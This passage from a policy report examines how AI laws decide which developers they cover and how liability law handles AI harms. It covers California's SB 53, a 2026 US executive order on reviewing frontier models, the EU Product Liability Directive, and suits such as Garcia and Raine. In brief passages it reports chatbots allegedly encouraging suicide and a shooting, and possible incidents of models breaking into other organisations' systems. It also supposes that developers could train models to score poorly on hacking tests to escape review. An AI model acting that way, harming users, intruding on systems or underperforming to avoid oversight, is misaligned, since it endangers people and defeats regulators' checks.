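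They argue partly that compute is becoming a worse proxy, as the previous section explained, and that it will become harder to count. If a model keeps learning after release, a regulator has to decide whether all the compute used to run it is training compute. If a covered model designs a more efficient architecture and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, it is unclear whether the new model should also be covered.

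Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger argument is that some dangers are not properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. It might also own one model that can act skilfully on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither may be very dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can turn risky overnight when a process inside the bank fails. A packaged drug does not change like this, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

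A company-based rule also avoids having to define when a model counts as new. Developers constantly adjust and recombine their models, so a duty that applies to each new model invites disputes over which changes count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

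Compute is still SB 53's first test, but many of its requirements concern the company's conduct, including security and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar mixture and call it a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 still requires a new report when a model is "substantially modified", and each large developer must explain in its framework what counts as a substantial modification.

#### Rich firms, small firms and firms in pieces

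A revenue test alone would cover a supermarket chain with a recipe chatbot. California avoids this by also requiring a frontier model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid it by counting only spending on general-purpose AI. Their trigger would still cover a rich company that spends heavily but builds mediocre models. That error would matter little if the law only required disclosure, but it would be serious under the strictest regime they mention, which resembles the supervision of nuclear plants.

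A small firm with a dangerous model is a bigger problem for these rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a rule for large companies would not cover them, and they say they have no very good answer. Restricting who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty, and it might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest investing heavily in defences. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledge the same gap and say that smaller companies' models may one day need additional legislation.

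Companies might also split up to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham split would be obvious. Both state laws combine the revenue of all companies under common control. They would still count a start-up's revenue separately if a technology giant held a large stake in it without controlling it.

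California's compute test has no rule for adding together the compute of affiliates. If one subsidiary trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, each could claim to have stayed below the threshold. New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which makes that claim harder to defend. A California court might well reject it too.

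Timing creates a more ordinary loophole, because both laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year and AI companies can grow very fast. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 does not become "large" until 2028. Companies seem unlikely to keep their revenue below $500 million deliberately, since few would turn customers away to avoid writing a safety framework.

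The table applies the different triggers to five invented developers.

| Developer | EU systemic-risk duties | SB 53, basic duties | SB 53, large-developer duties | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company selling a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Large company using the same model only internally | disputed | yes | yes | yes |
| Start-up with a 2 × 10^26 model on the EU market, $2 billion in research spending and $50 million in revenue | yes | yes | no | yes |
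| Large company selling weaker models of 5 × 10^25, with $3 billion in research spending | yes | no | no | yes |
| Small firm with a dangerous distilled model of 5 × 10^24 | only if designated | no | no | no |

The start-up in the third row shows why revenue is a weak measure. Investors can pay for an enormous training run years before customers do, and that run is counted in the company's research spending but not in its revenue.

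Another company-based proposal would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law. Lawfare reported in 2026 that the executive branch was actively considering one for AI. It described a design that would bind all frontier developers, which would still require a definition of "frontier developer". The Cato Institute points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US securities firms, as an example of a framework that keeps pace with its industry.

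### The federal turn of 2026

The Trump administration had promised not to interfere with the AI industry. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and on 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not define the term. Agencies were to develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify.

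The order describes the scheme as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the public lost access altogether. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the models returned on 1 July.

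On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' reprint of the CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

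Officials finished the framework in early August but were still keeping it secret in October. Citing people familiar with the matter, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, for *The Wall Street Journal*, that the framework covers closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking skills on performance benchmarks. It was likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. US models that anyone can download are exempt.

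A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly than compute or revenue does. The exemption for downloadable models fits the danger less well, because it lets them escape review even when their hacking skills equal those of a closed model that is reviewed. A developer can shut off access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

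### Discretion against gaming

The owners in Ludlow could brick up their tenth window because they knew the tax rose at ten, but a developer that doesn't know where the threshold lies cannot stop just below it. Officials who test the finished model can also account for distillation or long thinking time, which may not show up in a count of training operations. They can act within days, whereas California and New York cannot hold back a release at all under these laws.

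Secrecy protects the test only as long as companies don't know what it measures. If the press reports are right, companies know that it covers hacking and leaves out downloadable models. A developer could train a model to be poor at hacking while leaving its knowledge of biology intact, or escape review by publishing the model's parameters. Because officials have discretion, companies could also game the system by winning their favour.

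The delays so far have been short, about 19 days for Anthropic's models and 12 for OpenAI's. The bigger problem is that nobody can plan for the next one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the government will share test results only "as appropriate" and that developers have little ability to contest a finding. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reported that a month after the order, some in the industry were longing for Biden-style rules.

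Unpublished criteria also make it impossible to tell caution from favouritism. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models before the June controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this dispute, more than fear of the model, explains the controls. Conner grants that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. But he warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's product while clearing a rival's.

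The courts offer limited protection. In Just Security, J. Benton Heath argues that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. But when a company agrees to a request, judges have nothing to block, and after 12 June every developer knew the possible consequences of refusing.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so developers know whether they face review. Tax authorities similarly publish tax rates but not the formula that selects returns for audit. A public compute screen would have the same loopholes as the EU's threshold, so officials would also need the power to call in models below it, as the European Commission has. If officials had to give reasons and a court could review their decisions, developers could still use the screen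 to plan, but staying below it would not guarantee that they avoid review.

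## Rules that wait for harm: product liability, personality rights and consumer protection

Officials who test a model before its release have to predict what people will do with it, but courts in liability cases mostly don't, because they act after somebody has suffered damage. Harm is one element of the crime in the Take It Down Act, and which incidents developers must report under California's SB 53 depends on it. But in product liability, personality rights and consumer protection, harm is the main reason the law applies.

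Rules that wait for harm are attractive because they can cover new technology without restricting harmless uses of it. In 1985 the singer Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is unlawful in California, and a jury later awarded Midler $400,000. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI clone of her voice used in an advertisement, but not to one made for a joke at home.

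However, claimants must show not only harm but also a defect, carelessness, a lack of permission or an unfair practice. A knife maker, for example, does not have to pay for every cut finger. Many disputes about AI concern these additional conditions.

### Software as a product in the EU

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), ends that dispute by listing software in its definition of a product. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

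Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, but AI systems may not stay under them for long. Under the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a product that is substantially modified by an update, or by an AI system's continuous learning, counts as a new product from the day of the change. The recitals also count software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and an AI provider as a manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

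Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a severe skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, because the AI system is a product and its answer is information. According to the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, which helps the injured user. The company could still argue that words alone caused the injury.

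Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies the Directive's list of damage to some examples, assuming that the victim can prove a defect and that it caused the harm.

| Harm | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| A household robot's software fails and the robot injures someone | yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological illness | yes |
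| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs, and there is no backup | yes |
| The same agent deletes a law firm's files | no, because the data served professional purposes |
| A taxpayer follows a chatbot's wrong advice and loses money | no, because the loss is purely economic |
| Recruitment software discriminates against an applicant | no |
| A resident misses a vote because of a fake video about closing times | no |

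The Directive therefore does not cover many of the harms that lawmakers fear from AI. Victims may have claims under other laws, which the Directive leaves in place.

### Easier proof

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable misuse and the needs of its intended users. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so if an app for teenagers predictably endangers lonely teenagers, a notice in its settings will not protect the company from liability.

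Outsiders usually cannot see how an AI system works, so the Directive lets claimants with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the documents. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging functions the law requires. Breaking a rule that applies before an accident therefore makes it harder for a company to defend itself afterwards.

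Courts presume that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, courts also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The claimant need not explain the inner workings of the AI system. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, given the most advanced knowledge available. Developers often cannot explain why an AI model gave a particular answer, but this does not by itself establish the defence, because testers can discover that a model gives dangerous medical advice without knowing why. A company's own ignorance is not enough either, because the standard is the knowledge accessible to everyone.

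### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that a fault had caused the damage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The proposal could have helped people whose claims product liability leaves out, such as the rejected job applicant.

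The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. The announcement came in the same week that the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part but finds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Some governments and members of the European Parliament resisted the withdrawal (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*), but it became official on 6 October 2025.

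The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that claims based on fault now depend on each country's law. The same biased recruitment program could therefore lead to compensation in one member state but not in another, depending on how much the applicant has to prove about software that only its maker understands.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the United States, families have sued chatbot companies under ordinary state injury law. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included negligence, which requires carelessness, and strict product liability, which instead requires a defective product.

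Nobody disputed that the death of Garcia's son counted as harm. She had to show that the app was a product, that its design was defective and that the defect contributed to his death. The company replied that the app was a service and that its chatbot's words were speech, which users have a constitutional right to receive.

In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

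Conway's distinction resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. It works well for problems such as missing age checks but is harder to apply to a chatbot's emotional style, because that part of the design is visible only in the chatbot's words. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) regard a chatbot's human manner, long conversations and memory for personal details as basic design features that encourage emotional attachment.

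Garcia never had to prove her case to a jury. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four similar cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

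### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to the law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The article expresses doubt that courts will extend strict liability to language models.

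California law also lets claimants prove a defective design by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Since January 2026, the state has barred AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Neither point is conclusive, because an earlier illness can make a person more vulnerable to a dangerous product, and a chatbot can suggest a helpline in one message and cause harm in another. A jury would have to judge the conversations as a whole.

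The case is still pending. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", which would take it outside strict product liability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that courts have disagreed on whether social media is a product. The families' negligence claims depend less on whether ChatGPT is a product, but they require proof of carelessness.

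A Florida suit extends these theories to people who never used the chatbot. The plaintiff, suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Voices and likenesses

Personality rights protect a person's control over their name, face and voice. Unauthorised use can count as harm in itself, so the victim may not need to show an injury or a lost contract.

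The Beijing Internet Court applied this idea to voice cloning in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company. The software company used them to build a text-to-speech product, and an app sold the voice to the public. The court held that the right to one's voice covers an AI-generated voice if listeners can connect it with the person by its tone, intonation and style of pronunciation. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but that did not let it license an AI version of Yin's voice.

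The media company and the software company had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan, or roughly $35,000. The app's operator had to apologise but paid no damages, because it had obtained the voice lawfully and was not at fault. The harm was the use of a recognisable voice without consent, so the court still needed something like an appearance-based trigger to decide whose voice it was. An AI voice that resembles nobody's would not meet that trigger, even though it might take just as much work away from voice actors.

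Indian courts have moved faster and asked for less proof. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred unauthorised commercial use of the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including use with AI. The court considered the threat to his endorsement income and dignity harmful, and distinguished such use from satire and criticism. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh from AI tools that turned any recording into an imitation of his voice. Singh had avoided endorsements for years, so the harm included losing the choice not to sell his voice.

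Both Indian orders were interim measures, which a judge can grant before a full trial on a first impression of the evidence, so the courts were acting partly on likely harm. This speed matters when clips are spreading, and Indian courts also issue such orders against unknown defendants. But the person who made a clip may not have had a chance to argue that it was a joke. Celebrities have won most of the well-known orders, and the courts' reasoning about endorsements fits people whose fame has commercial value. China's Civil Code protects everyone's voice, including that of Yin, who was not a celebrity.

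### Likely injury and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against business practices without waiting for an injured customer to sue. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

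The agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Suppose an AI shopping agent wastes $3 for each of 20 million users. Few would hire a lawyer, but the total injury is $60 million. The statement also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the test is a poor fit for a chatbot that distresses users without causing physical or financial damage.

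The word "likely" gives officials considerable discretion, as the Rytr case shows. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed product reviews from a few words. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool was likely to flood the market with false reviews, and the company accepted an order to stop offering it. In December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, took a different view of the danger, though the tool and the evidence were the same. It set the order aside because it found that the complaint did not support a violation.

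In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. If the incidents include models breaking into other organisations' systems, it would have to explain how this injured consumers or was likely to.

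The FTC can also act against deceptive claims without proving injury, and state attorneys general are relying on similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. The examples of harm include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice. Poor tax advice would not count as harm under the EU's product rules. A state that proves a safety claim was false may not have to prove that the claim harmed a particular user.

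### Unprovable causes

Suppose a chatbot gives poor advice about medicines, and hospital admissions among its users rise from 100 to 130 a year. The chatbot has caused 30 admissions, but nobody can tell which ones. The probability that it caused any one patient's admission is 30 in 130, or 23 percent. American civil courts usually require more than 50 percent, so all 130 patients would lose. The EU's eased standard would probably not help them either, since 23 percent is too low to count as "likely". If admissions had risen to 210, the probability would be 52 percent, and all 210 patients could win, including 100 whose illness had another cause.

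Individual records can solve this problem. The Raines have their son's conversations, but somebody who read a false medical claim on an anonymous website may have no such record. Harm to public life, such as votes lost to a fake video, leaves even less evidence.

### Makers who cannot pay or whom nobody can find

Liability depends on the responsible party being able to pay. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. The start-up can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. A safeguard that removes the risk for $2 million a year would save society a net $8 million a year on average, but the start-up would lose money by buying it.

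The revised Product Liability Directive lets member states use compensation funds if the liable company is insolvent. This helps victims but gives the start-up no reason to buy the safeguard. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can turn to its importer or representative, and in some cases to the distributor or online marketplace. When someone uploads a deepfake anonymously, there is usually no such chain of sellers. Indian courts can get the clip taken down through orders against unknown defendants, but victims cannot collect damages from someone nobody has identified.

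The same limit applies to the largest companies once the damage is big enough. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed a million people, the developer would be bankrupt whether the court valued the damage at $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Once the damage exceeds what a company can pay, further harm doesn't increase its loss. The law also usually aims to restore victims to their earlier position, which no payment could do for the dead.

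### Settlements, terms of service and unasked questions

Companies cannot easily escape a rule that applies once harm occurs by changing their technique, but they can influence what courts decide by settling. The Garcia case settled before any trial or appeal, so its main legal result is Conway's order, which binds no other court. A company facing 33 suits could settle those with the most damaging evidence and take the weakest to trial, and the public would then see mostly verdicts in its favour.

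Settlements do not show that a company was liable, either. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes defendants facing expensive disclosure of internal documents and unpredictable juries even when they might win. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early rulings may give families false hope, or that the volume of lawsuits may destroy the AI industry. The first outcome is more consistent with the cases so far, since no appeals court has confirmed the families' theories.

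Companies also invoke their contract terms to avoid liability. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice on self-harm, TechSpot reports. OpenAI also cites a provision that users will not treat its output as their only source of truth. Such terms are weak protection against a claim that the company should have expected vulnerable teenagers to break them. They also cannot bind the victims of a shooting, who never agreed to them. In the EU, a company cannot limit its product liability by contract, though a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.

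The most harmful way to game these rules may be to avoid collecting evidence. Conway let Garcia's negligence claim proceed partly because the complaint alleged at length that the defendants knew of the dangers. Internal research on how a chatbot affects lonely users could therefore help a claimant, and a cautious lawyer might advise against doing it. The EU's objective standard of knowledge weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because companies have to disclose only evidence at their disposal, and a company that never ran a test has no results to disclose.

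A company that doesn't look for problems also takes a risk, because failing to look can itself be careless. The states suing OpenAI accuse it of insufficient safety testing and point to warnings from insiders. Ignorance is therefore a poor strategy for a company whose employees keep records and talk to the press, though it may work better for a small firm that attracts less attention.

### Deterrence before the damage

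Defenders of liability reply that it also affects what companies do before anyone is harmed. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and it often knows better than officials where its product is dangerous. Shavell's analysis of accidents supports this argument where companies can pay and victims are likely to sue.

Recent events are consistent with this. After the lawsuits, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations that November. Legislators and journalists were pressing both companies at the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. The sums can be large enough to matter. Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay US states $17 billion in a case about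 children and social media. That case also shows how slow deterrence can be, since the states sued in 2023 over products that children had already used for years.

Expected damages can also make companies too careful. A developer that pays for every conversation that ends badly, and earns nothing from those that help, may end any chat that mentions suicide. Some users the chat would have helped would then be left alone. Harm-based rules don't prohibit harmless uses, but companies may still block some of them because they have to decide which uses to allow before they know which will cause harm.

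Insurance can make liability a deterrent even for companies that could not pay the damages themselves. Suppose the law required the start-up in the earlier example to insure the full $1 billion. The premium would be at least $10 million a year, and an insurer that could check the safeguard would charge far less to a company that had it. Spending $2 million on the safeguard would then be worthwhile for the start-up too.

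This works only if insurers will sell the cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers can absorb many separate accidents, but one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also have little experience to draw on when pricing a rare disaster.

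The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts address dangers nobody can insure against by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A developer whose model caused $1 million in damage, but might have caused $100 billion, would pay for part of that larger risk. The judge or jury would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, which is the kind of prediction that liability was meant to avoid. The method also works only if a smaller accident happens first.
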